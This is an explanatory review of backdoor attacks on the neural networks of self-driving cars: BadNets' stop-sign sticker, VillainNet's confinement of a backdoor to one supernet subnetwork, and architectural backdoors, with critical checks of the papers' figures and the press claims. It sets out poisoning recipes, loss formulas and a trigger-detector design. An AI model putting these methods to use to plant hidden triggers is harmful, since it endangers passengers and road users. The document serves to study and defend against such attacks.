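# Backdoors in the shared neural networks of self-driving cars, and what triggers them

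## How shared networks, backdoors and triggers work

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour planted by an attacker that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. This condition, called the trigger, can be a pattern, an object, a type of weather or a movement. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. Backdoors are a concern for self-driving cars because the cars use neural networks to read road signs, track surrounding traffic and, increasingly, plan a path through it, and developers often start from models and code that other people have published. Several driving tasks, or several versions of one network, may also share learned parameters, so a backdoor in those parameters can affect all of them.

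### From sensor data to steering

Developers have traditionally split driving into four stages. Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a description of lanes, signs, cars and pedestrians. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. Planning works out the vehicle's path, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) contrasts this modular chain with end-to-end designs, which optimise the stages together.

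Developers use the end-to-end approach because separately built stages fit together badly. A perception module can score well on detection measures that have little to do with good planning, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. UniAD, a research system from 2023, therefore joins perception, prediction and planning in one network that outputs a list of future positions for the car. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), UniAD's developers validated it only in open loop, where the network plans against recorded drives and its decisions never change what happens next. A closed-loop test feeds each decision back into the scene.

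An attack that makes a car misread a sign causes a perception error, which becomes a driving error only if no later stage of the system corrects it.

The networks learn from labelled examples. A sign classifier passes an image through layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for each type of sign. The numbers in those layers are the weights. During training, an algorithm computes a loss, which grows with the gap between the network's outputs and the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The goal is to find weights θ that minimize the sum of L(F_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ), where xᵢ is a training image, zᵢ its label, F_θ the network and L the loss. Developers then measure accuracy on a validation set of images they kept out of training.

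This training procedure does not distinguish the features that developers wanted from other features that predict the label. If a yellow sticker reliably appears in training images labeled "speed limit", a network that responds to the sticker has a lower loss than one that ignores it.

### BadNets: the stop sign with a sticker

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used that weakness to create what has become the standard example of a backdoor. They started with 8,612 images of American road signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and a widely used object detector, Faster R-CNN. They pasted a picture of a sticker, roughly the size of a Post-it note relative to the sign, onto stop signs in some of the training images and changed the labels of those signs to "speed limit". They made three such networks, one each for a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, without changing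 the detector's structure.

Three measures describe the outcome of an experiment like this, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines them formally. The poisoning rate is the number of altered training examples divided by the size of the training set. Clean accuracy is the probability that the network labels an untouched test image correctly. The attack success rate is the probability that the network gives the attacker's chosen output when the image contains the trigger. An attacker wants high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate with the lowest poisoning rate that achieves both.

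The results of Gu and colleagues, in per cent:

| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

A customer who checks only the average would probably accept all three networks. But the middle column shows that the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points on ordinary speed-limit signs, and a class-by-class comparison with an honestly trained network would reveal that drop.

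The sticker covers part of the sign, but this obstruction explains only a small part of the errors, and the backdoor explains the rest. In a variant of the experiment where the attacker would accept any wrong label, yellow squares reduced the average accuracy of the network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3%.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence, so a trigger pasted into images digitally can also work as a physical object. However, one picture of one sign is little evidence of what would happen when a camera approaches the sign at speed, at changing angles and in changing light. The experiment did not involve a car, so it did not test whether one would have driven on.

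The 10% poisoning rate often cited from *BadNets* comes from a preliminary test on handwritten digits, where the attack worked even when only 10% of the training images were backdoored. Applying that figure to road signs would require further evidence.

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs carefully altered to exploit errors in an honestly trained network. With a backdoor, the attacker has changed the network beforehand and can choose the trigger freely. The trigger can be a sticker, but Abbasi and colleagues also list faint patterns blended across the whole image, natural attributes such as a pair of glasses, and geometric distortions.

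### One backbone, several tasks

Faster R-CNN already contains a simple form of sharing. One part extracts features from the image, and two other parts use those features, one to propose regions that may contain a sign and the other to classify those regions. The part that extracts features is called the shared backbone, and the parts that complete individual tasks are called heads.

Driving research has taken this arrangement much further. *UniLION* (2025) describes a backbone that compresses camera and lidar data into a single map-like view of the scene from above. Object detection, tracking, map segmentation, motion prediction and planning all use that view in parallel. This saves computation, but if a trigger distorts the shared features, every head receives the distorted version. Only an experiment can show how much each task suffers.

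*BadNets* describes an early test of whether a backdoor survives retraining. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads the backdoored American sign network, keeps its feature-extracting layers and retrains the rest on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network derived from a clean original. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean-derived network. The user's retraining data contained no poisoned images, so the damage must have come through the inherited layers.

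The damage was also much weaker. The trigger had previously produced one chosen label more than nine times in ten, but now it only made mistakes more common. In one version, Gu and colleagues strengthened the effect, reducing accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but accuracy on signs without it also dropped, to 68.3%. A user who had a network without the backdoor for comparison might have noticed that drop.

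### The supernet and its 2 × 10¹⁹ subnetworks

A supernet shares weights between versions of the same network. Chips differ in speed and memory, and a developer who trains a separate network for each chip has to repeat the full training every time. In *Once-for-All*, Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019) instead trained one set of weights from which a user can run a very large number of smaller networks, called subnetworks, without retraining.

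Their supernet processes an image in five stages. For each stage the user picks two, three or four layers. For each layer the user picks one of three widths, meaning how many feature detectors work side by side, and one of three kernel sizes, meaning how large a patch each detector covers at a time. The usual count follows from those choices:

- Three widths times three kernel sizes give 9 options per layer.
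- A stage therefore has 9² = 81 versions with two layers, 9³ = 729 with three and 9⁴ = 6,561 with four, or 7,371 altogether.
- Five stages, each free to vary independently, give (9² + 9³ + 9⁴)⁵ = 7,371⁵, which is about 2 × 10¹⁹.

Each subnetwork can also take images in 25 different sizes. The whole collection needs 7.7 million parameters because the subnetworks are nested. A shallower version of a stage uses the first layers of the deeper version, a narrower layer uses the most important detectors of the wider layer, and a small kernel is the centre of a large one with a minor correction.

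Because the subnetworks overlap, an adjustment that helps one during training can harm another. Cai and colleagues addressed this with progressive shrinking. They trained the largest network first, then continued training while adding subnetworks with smaller kernels, then ones with fewer layers, and finally ones with narrower layers. Throughout the later steps they also used distillation, in which the smaller subnetworks learned from both the correct labels and the probabilities that the largest network assigned to each class. In a direct comparison on one subnetwork, progressive shrinking raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from 71.5% to 74.8%.

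Because subnetworks share weights, a backdoor trained into one tends to spread to its neighbours. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) set out to overcome this obstacle for attackers.

There are too many subnetworks, 2 × 10¹⁹, to measure one by one, so Cai and colleagues measured the accuracy of 16,000 and trained a small separate network to predict the rest. That predictor and a table of running times let them search for subnetworks with a good balance between accuracy and latency, the time a network takes to produce an answer. A subnetwork lies on the accuracy-latency frontier if no other subnetwork is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Any subnetwork off the frontier is a poor choice, because the user could gain accuracy or speed without losing any of the other.

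The prediction of accuracy on ordinary images was good, with a typical error of 0.21 percentage points, but it does not show how an unmeasured subnetwork responds to a trigger.

### Who or what picks the subnetwork

In the original use of *Once-for-All*, an engineer selects one subnetwork for a device and installs only that one. *SuperServe* (Khare, Garg and colleagues, 2023) keeps the whole supernet in memory and switches between subnetworks while it runs. It skips layers and uses only part of a layer's width as required. A switch takes less than a millisecond, far less time than loading a separate network into a graphics processor.

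The selection rule is the code that chooses which subnetwork to run. In *SuperServe*, the choice depends on how much time remains before the most urgent request misses its deadline, not on the content of the image. When requests pile up, the rule picks a faster, less accurate subnetwork, and when the load eases it returns to a slower, more accurate one. Khare and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles as a possible use, because the rate of requests in a car changes with terrain and time of day, but they ran their experiments on eight graphics processors, with synthetic workloads and one derived from Microsoft's cloud service. Their results show that fast switching works as a serving technique, but not that cars on the road use it.

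The rule in *SuperServe* chooses among only the roughly 1,000 subnetworks on the frontier, out of the 10¹⁹ in total. The system has to store some statistics for each subnetwork in advance, because without them accuracy fell to as little as 10%. An operator of such a system would therefore know which subnetworks can run, and a defender who obtained that list would have far fewer than 10¹⁹ to search.

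In other networks, the image determines how much computation is used. Cai and colleagues review several such designs. Some have early exits, so the network can produce an answer for an easy image after only a few layers. Others have small gates that skip layers or remove feature detectors depending on the input. This difference from *SuperServe* matters for security. Someone who can place an object in front of the camera cannot directly set a computer's queue of requests, but in a network with gates or early exits, the same object might act as a trigger and also affect which layers run.

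### Three roles for the weather

Accounts of these attacks often mention rain, but not always in the same sense. To separate these senses, let x be a camera image, T(x) the same image with a sticker or other trigger object added, and W(x) an image of the same scene in bad weather. Let f be the network, and f_s the network when subnetwork s runs.

- Weather can be the trigger itself. The attacker has trained the network so that f(W(x)) is the wrong answer of his choice, and no sticker is necessary. He need not be anywhere near the car, but he has no control over when it rains.
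- Weather can be a disturbance that another trigger must survive. The sticker is still what sets off the backdoor, and the relevant quantity is f(W(T(x))). Water on the lens or poor light may hide the sticker and reduce the attack success rate.
- Weather can decide which subnetwork runs. A selection rule r maps the driving conditions w to a subnetwork, so the output is f_s(T(x)) with s = r(w). If only one subnetwork has the backdoor, the sticker works when the rule picks that subnetwork and does little or nothing otherwise.

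*VillainNet* belongs under the last heading. Oygenblik and colleagues illustrate their attack with a car that slows down in a storm and switches to a larger, more accurate subnetwork, which contains the backdoor. The trigger in their introductory experiment is a black square on pictures of road signs. With that trigger, the backdoor in the illustrated scenario would activate only if the car saw a square while using the larger subnetwork.

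Georgia Tech's January 2026 press release, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, blurs the difference between making a network mislabel an image and taking control of a vehicle. It says a taxi's response to rainfall could trigger the backdoor, then describes attackers controlling the vehicle and holding its passengers hostage. The underlying experiments measured how networks label images. Whether a wrong label would let an attacker control a taxi also depends on the planner, the control system and any other sensors the vehicle has.

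If an attack relies on the selection rule, its chance of success is the probability that the rule picks the affected subnetwork, times the probability that the trigger is in view while that subnetwork runs, times the subnetwork's attack success rate. Even if that last rate is 99%, the overall chance can be much lower. Rain that causes the car to switch subnetworks also falls on the sticker and the lens, so it can change how the trigger looks to the camera. An experimenter who selects the subnetwork by hand and tests it on dry images measures f_s(T(x)), where T adds the trigger to the image x, but a car in a storm would compute f_s(W(T(x))), where W is the effect of the weather.

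### Where an attacker can get in

The most familiar way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. Someone who collects, stores or labels images can alter a fraction of them without touching the network. In *BadNets*, the poisoned images had the wrong labels, so a careful reviewer could have caught a stop sign labeled as a speed limit. Abbasi and colleagues also describe clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

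A shared pretrained model gives the attacker more freedom, because the recipient may never see the data it was trained on. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and accepts it if it reaches a target accuracy, as well as a user who downloads a finished model. Supernets give users more reason to download, because they take so long to train. Training the *Once-for-All* supernet took about 1,200 hours of graphics-processor time, and Cai and colleagues released their code together with 50 pretrained models. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, offers *Once-for-All* models through its public hub. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with these files, but they show how common it is to build on weights that somebody else trained.

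Reused code may be the easiest entry point for developers to overlook. An architectural backdoor is in the code that defines a network's structure rather than in the learned weights. The rule that selects a subnetwork is also code. Oygenblik and colleagues assume that their attacker knows this rule, perhaps after reverse-engineering it, and they include insiders and malware on training servers among the ways to alter a supernet's code or data. Developers who switch subnetworks at run time therefore need to protect the selection rule as well as they protect the weights.

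## The supernet experiment: confining a backdoor to one subnetwork

A backdoor trained into one subnetwork of a supernet tends to spread to the others, so a tester who picks a subnetwork at random has a good chance of seeing it. To prevent this, the VillainNet training method makes the backdoor strong in one subnetwork of the attacker's choice and weak in most of the rest.

### Ordinary poisoning reaches every subnetwork

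Oygenblik and colleagues first tested how well existing methods could confine a backdoor to one subnetwork. They trained a supernet based on MobileNetV3, a compact image network, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of individual signs. It reached a clean accuracy of about 96%. They then added a black square to 10% of the training images, gave those images the attacker's label and continued training the whole supernet on the altered data. Virtually every subnetwork they sampled afterwards, whatever its size, had an attack success rate close to 100%, and clean accuracy did not change.

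A more careful attacker would train only the subnetwork he wants to corrupt. The researchers tried this on a medium-sized subnetwork, measuring size by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) needed to process an image. The subnetworks ranged from 123 to 445 million FLOPs (MFLOPs). The attack still succeeded more than 50% of the time in every subnetwork over roughly 150 MFLOPs. The backdoor was weaker in subnetworks that differed more from the target, but a tester could hardly have missed it.

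The subnetworks are nested, so training the medium one to react to a black square also changes the larger ones. Ordinary training doesn't counteract this, because it never pairs the square with the correct label when training the other subnetworks.

### Different labels for the same image

VillainNet trains the shared weights to confine the backdoor to the target subnetwork. At each step, it trains the target to give the attacker's label for images that contain the trigger, and trains a second subnetwork, drawn at random, to give the correct label for the same images. The shared weights can satisfy both objectives only if the backdoor is tied to the particular combination of layers and widths that distinguishes the target.

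The loss for one step combines the two demands:

δ(s_p, s_r) · L_r + p · L_p

Here s_p is the target subnetwork and s_r is the randomly drawn one. L_p is s_p's loss on the triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, and L_r is s_r's loss on the same images, measured against the correct label. The constant p sets the overall weight given to the backdoor. The factor δ is a distance between the two subnetworks, scaled between 0 and 1.

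The published formula trains the randomly drawn subnetwork on clean images, but the published algorithm trains it on images with the trigger. The algorithm is the more plausible version, because a subnetwork would be unlikely to learn to ignore the square without training on correctly labelled signs that have one.

The distance factor lets the backdoor remain in subnetworks that resemble the target. If a very different subnetwork responds to the trigger, the error counts heavily and training corrects it, but the same error in a similar subnetwork counts for little. An attacker might want this because, as Oygenblik and colleagues argue, a system with 10¹⁹ possible subnetworks will almost never run one particular subnetwork. A backdoor that covers a group of similar subnetworks is more likely to be running when the trigger appears, but it also gives a tester more subnetworks in which to find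 it.

The argument about 10¹⁹ choices is weaker for a system like SuperServe, which runs only about 1,000 subnetworks from a stored list. An attacker who knew the list could target one subnetwork that the selection rule often picks, and would have less need to target a neighbourhood of subnetworks.

### Three measures of distance

Oygenblik and colleagues tried three versions of δ:

- FLOP distance is the difference in computation between two subnetworks, divided by the difference between the largest and the smallest subnetwork.
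- Architectural edit distance compares their structure. It adds up the differences in width at every layer position, adds twice the differences in the number of layers per stage, and divides by the same sum for the largest and smallest subnetworks.
- Shared-parameter distance is the number of parameters that the two have in common, divided by the number of parameters in the target.

In the MobileNetV3 supernet, the smallest subnetwork needs 123 MFLOPs, the medium 230 and the largest 445. The FLOP distance between the smallest and the medium is therefore (230 − 123)/(445 − 123) = 107/322, or about 0.33.

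The edit distance adds the width differences across all layer positions to twice the depth differences across all stages, then divides the total by the difference between the smallest and largest subnetworks. The supernet has five stages with room for four layers each, which makes 20 layer positions. The smallest subnetwork has width setting 3 and two layers per stage, and the medium has width setting 4 and three layers per stage, so they differ by 20 × 1 + 2 × 5 × 1 = 30. The largest has width setting 6 and four layers per stage, so it differs from the smallest by 20 × 3 + 2 × 5 × 2 = 80. The edit distance between the smallest and the medium is therefore 30/80, or 0.375. If the medium subnetwork is the target and training draws the smallest, the correct labels count for roughly a third of their full weight under either measure.

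FLOP distance and edit distance can also differ sharply. Oygenblik and colleagues compare a subnetwork that has moderate width and depth in three of its stages with one that is wide and deep in a single stage. Both need about 182 MFLOPs, so their FLOP distance is less than 0.001, but their edit distance is about 0.4 (the published figure before scaling is 32, although the formula gives 34). If the first subnetwork were the target, training with FLOP distance would hardly discourage the backdoor in the second, while training with edit distance would discourage it quite strongly.

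An attacker who wants to attack a car whenever it runs a slow, heavy subnetwork would therefore prefer FLOP distance, which spreads the backdoor over a range of computing loads. Edit distance suits an attacker targeting one exact design.

### The shared-parameter formula measures overlap

The third measure is large for similar subnetworks, although a distance should be small for them. It is 1 when the other subnetwork contains all the target's parameters and 0 when it contains none. Oygenblik and colleagues describe the scale this way, yet they put the number in the same place in the loss as the other two distances.

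Taken literally, this reverses the weighting. The subnetworks with most in common with the target get the strongest training against the backdoor, and those with little in common get hardly any. This contradicts the stated principle of correcting distant subnetworks most, but it would be a sensible way to confine the backdoor to a single subnetwork, because the subnetworks most similar to the target are the most likely to inherit it.

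The program probably did not use one minus the overlap, given the result for the smallest subnetwork. That subnetwork's weights sit inside nearly all the larger ones, so its overlap with them should be close to 1 and one minus the overlap close to 0. The larger subnetworks would then have received almost no training against the backdoor, which should have spread widely. Instead, the highest success rate among 1,000 sampled subnetworks was 18.3%. The literal formula fits this result better, although it would give all the larger subnetworks about the same weight and so could not distinguish closely related subnetworks from distant ones. The researchers' released code could show which version they ran.

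### What the attacker has to control

The attacker in VillainNet alters training images, as the phrase "poisoning attack" in the paper's full title suggests, but also controls the training itself. The attacker decides which subnetworks train at each step, which label each one receives and how much each error counts. Someone who only adds altered images to a public data set controls none of this and could carry out only ordinary poisoning, which put a backdoor in practically every subnetwork in the first experiment.

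The attacker must therefore train the supernet, be able to change the training code, or download a clean supernet, retrain it and publish the result. Oygenblik and colleagues also suggest federated learning, in which many devices send updates to a common model, as a possible route, but they know of no documented case.

Retraining a published supernet takes little computation compared with building one. The complete evaluation, including dozens of separate attacks, took about 100 hours on a university cluster with eight graphics processors.

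The attacker must also predict which subnetwork the selection rule will pick in the situation he cares about, and target that one. If the operator later changes the rule or uses a different list of subnetworks, even for ordinary engineering reasons, the car may never run the one with the backdoor.

### Results on photographs and traffic signs

The main evaluation used two supernets. Subnetworks of the MobileNetV3 supernet have between 2.2 and 6.1 million weights. The other supernet was based on ResNet, a family of larger image networks, and the researchers narrowed it to fit their processors. After narrowing, its subnetworks had between 121 and 571 million weights. The researchers trained each supernet on the German signs and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

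The trigger was a coloured square added digitally to 10% of the training images, green for CIFAR-10 and red for the signs. For every combination of supernet and image collection, Oygenblik and colleagues attacked six subnetworks, one at a time, from the smallest to the largest. All 24 attacks used FLOP distance. These were the attack success rates on the targeted subnetwork, in per cent:

| Images and supernet | Smallest | Low | Medium | High | Higher | Largest |
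|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV3 | 99.4 | 93.6 | 99.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Traffic signs, MobileNetV3 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 80.7 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 97.4 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 94.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the success rate as approximately 99%. That fairly describes the larger supernet on CIFAR-10, but only half of the 24 attacks reached 99%, including just three of the twelve on traffic signs. With the smaller supernet, success rates on traffic signs ranged from 75.0% to 99.3%. They average 90.7%, although the paper's text gives 88.6%.

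The lower sign results matter more than the average suggests. According to Oygenblik and colleagues, only three of the six target subnetworks lie on the accuracy-latency frontier: the smallest, medium and largest. In the smaller supernet, the attack on signs succeeded 75.0%, 91.2% and 80.7% of the time in these three, an average of 82.3%, and close to 99% of the time in each of the other three. A system that selects subnetworks only from the frontier, as SuperServe does, would never run the ones in which this attack worked best. The same supernet showed the reverse pattern on CIFAR-10, so being on the frontier does not in itself seem to protect a subnetwork.

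Clean accuracy on signs held up well. The targeted subnetworks scored between 94.2% and 95.9%, compared with about 96% for the smaller supernet before the attack. On CIFAR-10 the drop was sometimes clearer. The medium subnetwork of the smaller supernet scored 83.5% when it was the target, but 87.9% to 88.7% when another subnetwork was. When targeted, it was also less accurate than the smallest subnetwork in the same supernet, which scored 86.0%. An operator who measured both before deployment would find the medium one slower and less accurate, and would have good reason to drop it from the list even without suspecting a backdoor.

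Such a reversal does not reliably indicate a backdoor, because in the sign experiments the largest subnetwork of the smaller supernet often scored slightly below the medium one even when the backdoor was elsewhere. The reversal is a problem for the storm scenario, though, in which the car switches to a heavier subnetwork because it is more accurate. When the largest subnetwork was the target, its clean accuracy on signs was 94.4%, compared with 95.3% for the medium one. A rule based on accuracy measured after the attack would therefore not favor the largest subnetwork.

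The results are single figures with no range over repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how much of a one-point difference is chance. A second set of experiments provides a partial check. It covered three of the same cases (traffic signs, the smaller supernet and FLOP distance) and gave 76.3%, 91.5% and 80.6%, all within 1.3 points of the first set. The note to those results describes the trigger as green, whereas the earlier sign experiments used red. If both notes are right, the colour of the square made little difference.

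### How far the backdoor spread

After each of the 24 attacks, Oygenblik and colleagues measured the smallest, medium and largest subnetworks to see whether the backdoor had spread beyond the target subnetwork. For traffic signs and the smaller supernet, the attack success rate in the non-target benchmark subnetworks was between 1.7% and 4.7%. A clean supernet had a rate of about 3.3%, because it also outputs the attacker's label occasionally. The same check on CIFAR-10 gave 9.8% to 14.3%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

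The backdoor spread more between subnetworks in the larger supernet. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor aimed at the second-heaviest subnetwork, which needs 57.5 billion operations per image, also worked 72.3% of the time in the heaviest one. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that similarities in structure may have caused this. They attribute the result in their text to an attack on a subnetwork of about 51 billion operations, but their results table gives 9.66% for that attack and lists the 72.3% in the next row, for the 57.5 billion target.

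Another row may show a worse leak. For the low-computation target of the larger supernet on CIFAR-10, the table lists a success rate of 99.4% in the smallest subnetwork, which was not the target. The same row lists a clean accuracy of 15.6% and a success rate of 84.4% for the medium subnetwork, and 6.31% and 84.22% for the largest. These four numbers would make sense if the accuracy and success columns were swapped, because the surrounding rows also have clean accuracies near 84%. A swap would not explain the smallest subnetwork's result, however, because its listed clean accuracy of 80.3% is already plausible. Either the 99.4% is a copying error or the backdoor spread almost completely into a subnetwork that the attack was supposed to leave unaffected. The paper's text counts this row among its examples of highly selective poisoning and does not discuss the 99.4%.

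The leaks on traffic signs were smaller in the larger supernet, reaching at most 17.0% in the benchmark subnetworks. The text gives an average of 2.1% for the untargeted ones, but the numbers in the table average 3.7%.

Three benchmark subnetworks are a thin sample, so the researchers also drew 1,000 at random in a further set of experiments with traffic signs and the smaller supernet. They compared the three distances with a version of the attack that used no distance at all. The last column gives the highest success rate found in any of the 1,000 subnetworks, in per cent:

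| Target | Distance used | Success on the target | Highest success in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | None | 94.3 | 65.4 |
| Smallest | FLOP | 76.3 | 19.7 |
| Smallest | Edit | 81.5 | 20.9 |
| Smallest | Shared-parameter | 83.1 | 18.3 |
| Medium | None | 95.9 | 82.1 |
| Medium | FLOP | 91.5 | 46.1 |
| Medium | Edit | 89.1 | 37.7 |
| Medium | Shared-parameter | 92.2 | 38.6 |
| Largest | None | 97.4 | 44.9 |
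| Largest | FLOP | 80.6 | 8.5 |
| Largest | Edit | 88.6 | 14.5 |
| Largest | Shared-parameter | 99.4 | 11.1 |

Confining the backdoor usually made it less effective on the target subnetwork. For the smallest target, adding FLOP distance cut the worst leak from 65.4% to 19.7%, but it also cut success on the target by 18 points. The medium subnetwork was the hardest to isolate. With every distance, at least one sampled subnetwork still followed the trigger more than a third of the time. This differs greatly from the statement in the paper's introductory experiment that success stayed near the guessing rate across all the sampled subnetworks when the medium one was the target.

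One attack, which used shared-parameter distance and targeted the largest subnetwork, avoided the trade-off. The backdoor worked 99.4% of the time in the target and at most 11.1% of the time in the other sampled subnetworks. This is the best evidence that a supernet can hold a strong backdoor with hardly any leakage, but it comes from one combination of target, distance and data set. The definition of shared-parameter distance is also unclear, so the code is worth checking.

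Oygenblik and colleagues describe the loss without a distance in two incompatible ways. When they introduce the distances, they write that this simpler loss confined the backdoor to the target and so left the attacker with too little flexibility. But in their measurements, the backdoor spread furthest with this loss in all three groups, up to 82.1%, and they later cite those results as the reason for using a distance. The measurements are better evidence than the earlier remark.

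Most subnetworks in the sample behaved normally. For each of the three distances, the average success rate over the 1,000 subnetworks was between 1.8% and 6.0%, close to the 3.3% of a supernet without a backdoor. The high values in the last column belong to a minority of subnetworks, and its size determines how long a tester would have to search.

### The storm scenario is an illustration

Oygenblik and colleagues' drawing of the car that switches subnetworks in a storm gives attack success rates of about 100% in the storm, 5% in drizzle and 0% in sunshine. These rates are an attacker's goals, not measured results. The evaluation had no images sorted by weather, no code that chose a subnetwork based on driving conditions and no vehicle. The researchers activated each subnetwork themselves and tested it on benchmark images.

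For the largest subnetwork, which stands for the storm in the drawing, the backdoor's success rate on traffic signs under FLOP distance was 80.7% in one supernet and 94.7% in the other. These rates apply only to images that contain the square, so a storm alone would not set off the backdoor.

The benchmark pictures also simplify the task. Each shows one sign cut out of its surroundings, so the network only has to name it. A car must first find the sign in a street scene and then recognise it over many frames as it comes closer. The squares were also added digitally rather than printed.

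Oygenblik and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They write that connecting abstract supernet operations to a real attack remains difficult without close knowledge of the system, and that they tested no production system. But in their conclusion, they present VillainNet as the first method to link the effect of a poisoning attack directly to the real-time conditions in which an AI system operates. Their experiments support a link only between the attack's effect and the subnetwork that is running, and they assume the connection between driving conditions and that subnetwork.

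### From the paper to the press release

Georgia Tech went further in its January 2026 press release, saying that the attack "can impact any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI". The method works on a supernet whose operator switches subnetworks while the car is driving, and Oygenblik and colleagues tested it only on supernets from the Once-for-All family. They expect it to work on future designs with some engineering effort. They do not identify a car that uses a supernet, so the number of vehicles currently exposed to this attack is unknown and could be zero. A car with a single fixed network can also have a backdoor, but the attacker then has no clean subnetworks among which to hide it.

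The release also gave a success rate of 99% without naming a data set. The results closest to that figure come mostly from CIFAR-10, though readers would naturally assume it describes driving. On the smaller sign supernet, the attack failed on a quarter of the triggered images when it targeted the smallest subnetwork. The release's other prominent figure, a 66-fold increase in testing effort, comes from the random samples described above, and evaluating it requires separately examining how testers search.

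David Oygenblik, the study's lead researcher, told the university that defenders have to find a needle among as many as 10 quintillion straws. That figure, 10¹⁹, is the number of subnetworks in the original Once-for-All design, where each layer can have its own width. In the supernets tested here, all the layers of a stage share one width, according to an appendix to the paper. With three widths and three depths for each of five stages, there are 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations. If each layer could still have its own kernel size, as in the original design, there would be (3 × (3² + 3³ + 3⁴))⁵ = 351⁵, or about 5 × 10¹², which is still less than a millionth of 10¹⁹. Checking 5 × 10¹² subnetworks one by one would be infeasible, but a determined laboratory might be able to check 59,049 small ones.

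Press coverage omitted more of the conditions. *Un “punto ciego” de la IA podría permitir a ciberdelincuentes secuestrar vehículos*, published in the Spanish newspaper El Periódico in February 2026, reported that the malicious behaviour activates when the vehicle detects rain or a certain traffic pattern, with success rates near 99% once activated. The article leaves out the visible square and presents weather, originally one possible reason for a switch, as the trigger itself. It also lists the theft of routes and the manipulation of destinations among the dangers, but a network that classifies road signs has no access to either, and the experiments did not involve navigation.

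The finding still matters. Before VillainNet, a developer could reasonably have hoped that a backdoor in a supernet would show up in any subnetwork they tested. The paper's results on benchmark images show that developers can't rely on this.

### Reproduction and follow-up work

Outsiders have checked the results once, in a limited way. The lead researcher reported in *VillainNet Presented at CCS25* (Oygenblik, 2025) that the conference's artifact evaluation committee had awarded the work all three of its badges: Available, Functional and Results Reproducible. Such committees run the researchers' software and compare its output with the paper. The last badge is good evidence that the main numbers were not invented or mistyped wholesale, and that the program does roughly what the paper describes. It is weaker evidence that the results hold for other supernets, triggers or data, because the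 committee worked with the same materials as the researchers.

Those materials are public in a 5.7-gigabyte package that Oygenblik and colleagues deposited on Zenodo, a research archive, in September 2025. They cut appendices from the conference version because of page limits, but the first author has posted a longer version on his website. It has the same result tables, including the row with the apparently swapped columns.

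No independent replication or extension of VillainNet appears to have been published by early October 2026. The conference publisher's page for the paper showed 1,286 downloads and no citations on January 26, 2026, but that was only two months after publication, too early for the counts to mean much. The press release and the newspaper report that followed added no experiments.

A replication could start with two simple checks: rerunning the low-computation attack on the larger supernet to see whether the smallest subnetwork reached 99.4%, and reading the code for the shared-parameter distance. A more informative test would add a working selection rule and images taken in different weather, so that the rule rather than the researcher chose the subnetwork. It should also include a developer who retrains the downloaded supernet on their own clean data before using it. The published experiments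 do not cover that case, although many developers would use the file that way, and in *BadNets* retraining on Swedish signs left a much weaker backdoor.

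## Backdoors in the architecture and in other shared networks

Retraining a downloaded supernet from scratch on clean data would remove a backdoor like VillainNet's, because that backdoor is in the learned weights and retraining replaces them all. An architectural backdoor can survive, because developers usually keep the code that defines a network's structure when they retrain it.

The evidence for such backdoors comes from researchers who build a network with a backdoor in an unusual place and test whether it works. A successful test proves that a backdoor can be hidden there and shows which precautions fail, but it does not show that any attacker has done so. Results on small digital images are also weak evidence of whether a camera on a moving car would pick up the trigger.

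### A fixed detector beside the learned layers

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, introduced the idea with AlexNet, an older image classifier. Its convolutional layers extract features from the image, and its last layers turn those features into a class. Between the two is a pooling step, which shrinks the features to a fixed size and has no learned weights. The researchers altered the network there:

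1. They added a connection that carries the original image directly to the pooling step, past all the convolutional layers.
2. They put a detector on that connection. It consists of fixed arithmetic and gives a large number when the trigger is in the image and a number near zero otherwise.
3. They added the detector's output to the features that go into the last layers.

The attacker needs the direct connection because they cannot know what weights the victim's training will produce, so they cannot predict how several learned layers would transform the trigger.

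An early version responded to a block of white pixels, but other white areas could also trigger it. The final version responds to a small black-and-white checkerboard. It measures the amounts of white and black in each 3 × 3 pixel region and multiplies them. In a simplified form of this calculation, a checkerboard with five white and four black pixels scores 5/9 × 4/9, or about 0.25, while an all-white region scores 1 × 0 = 0.

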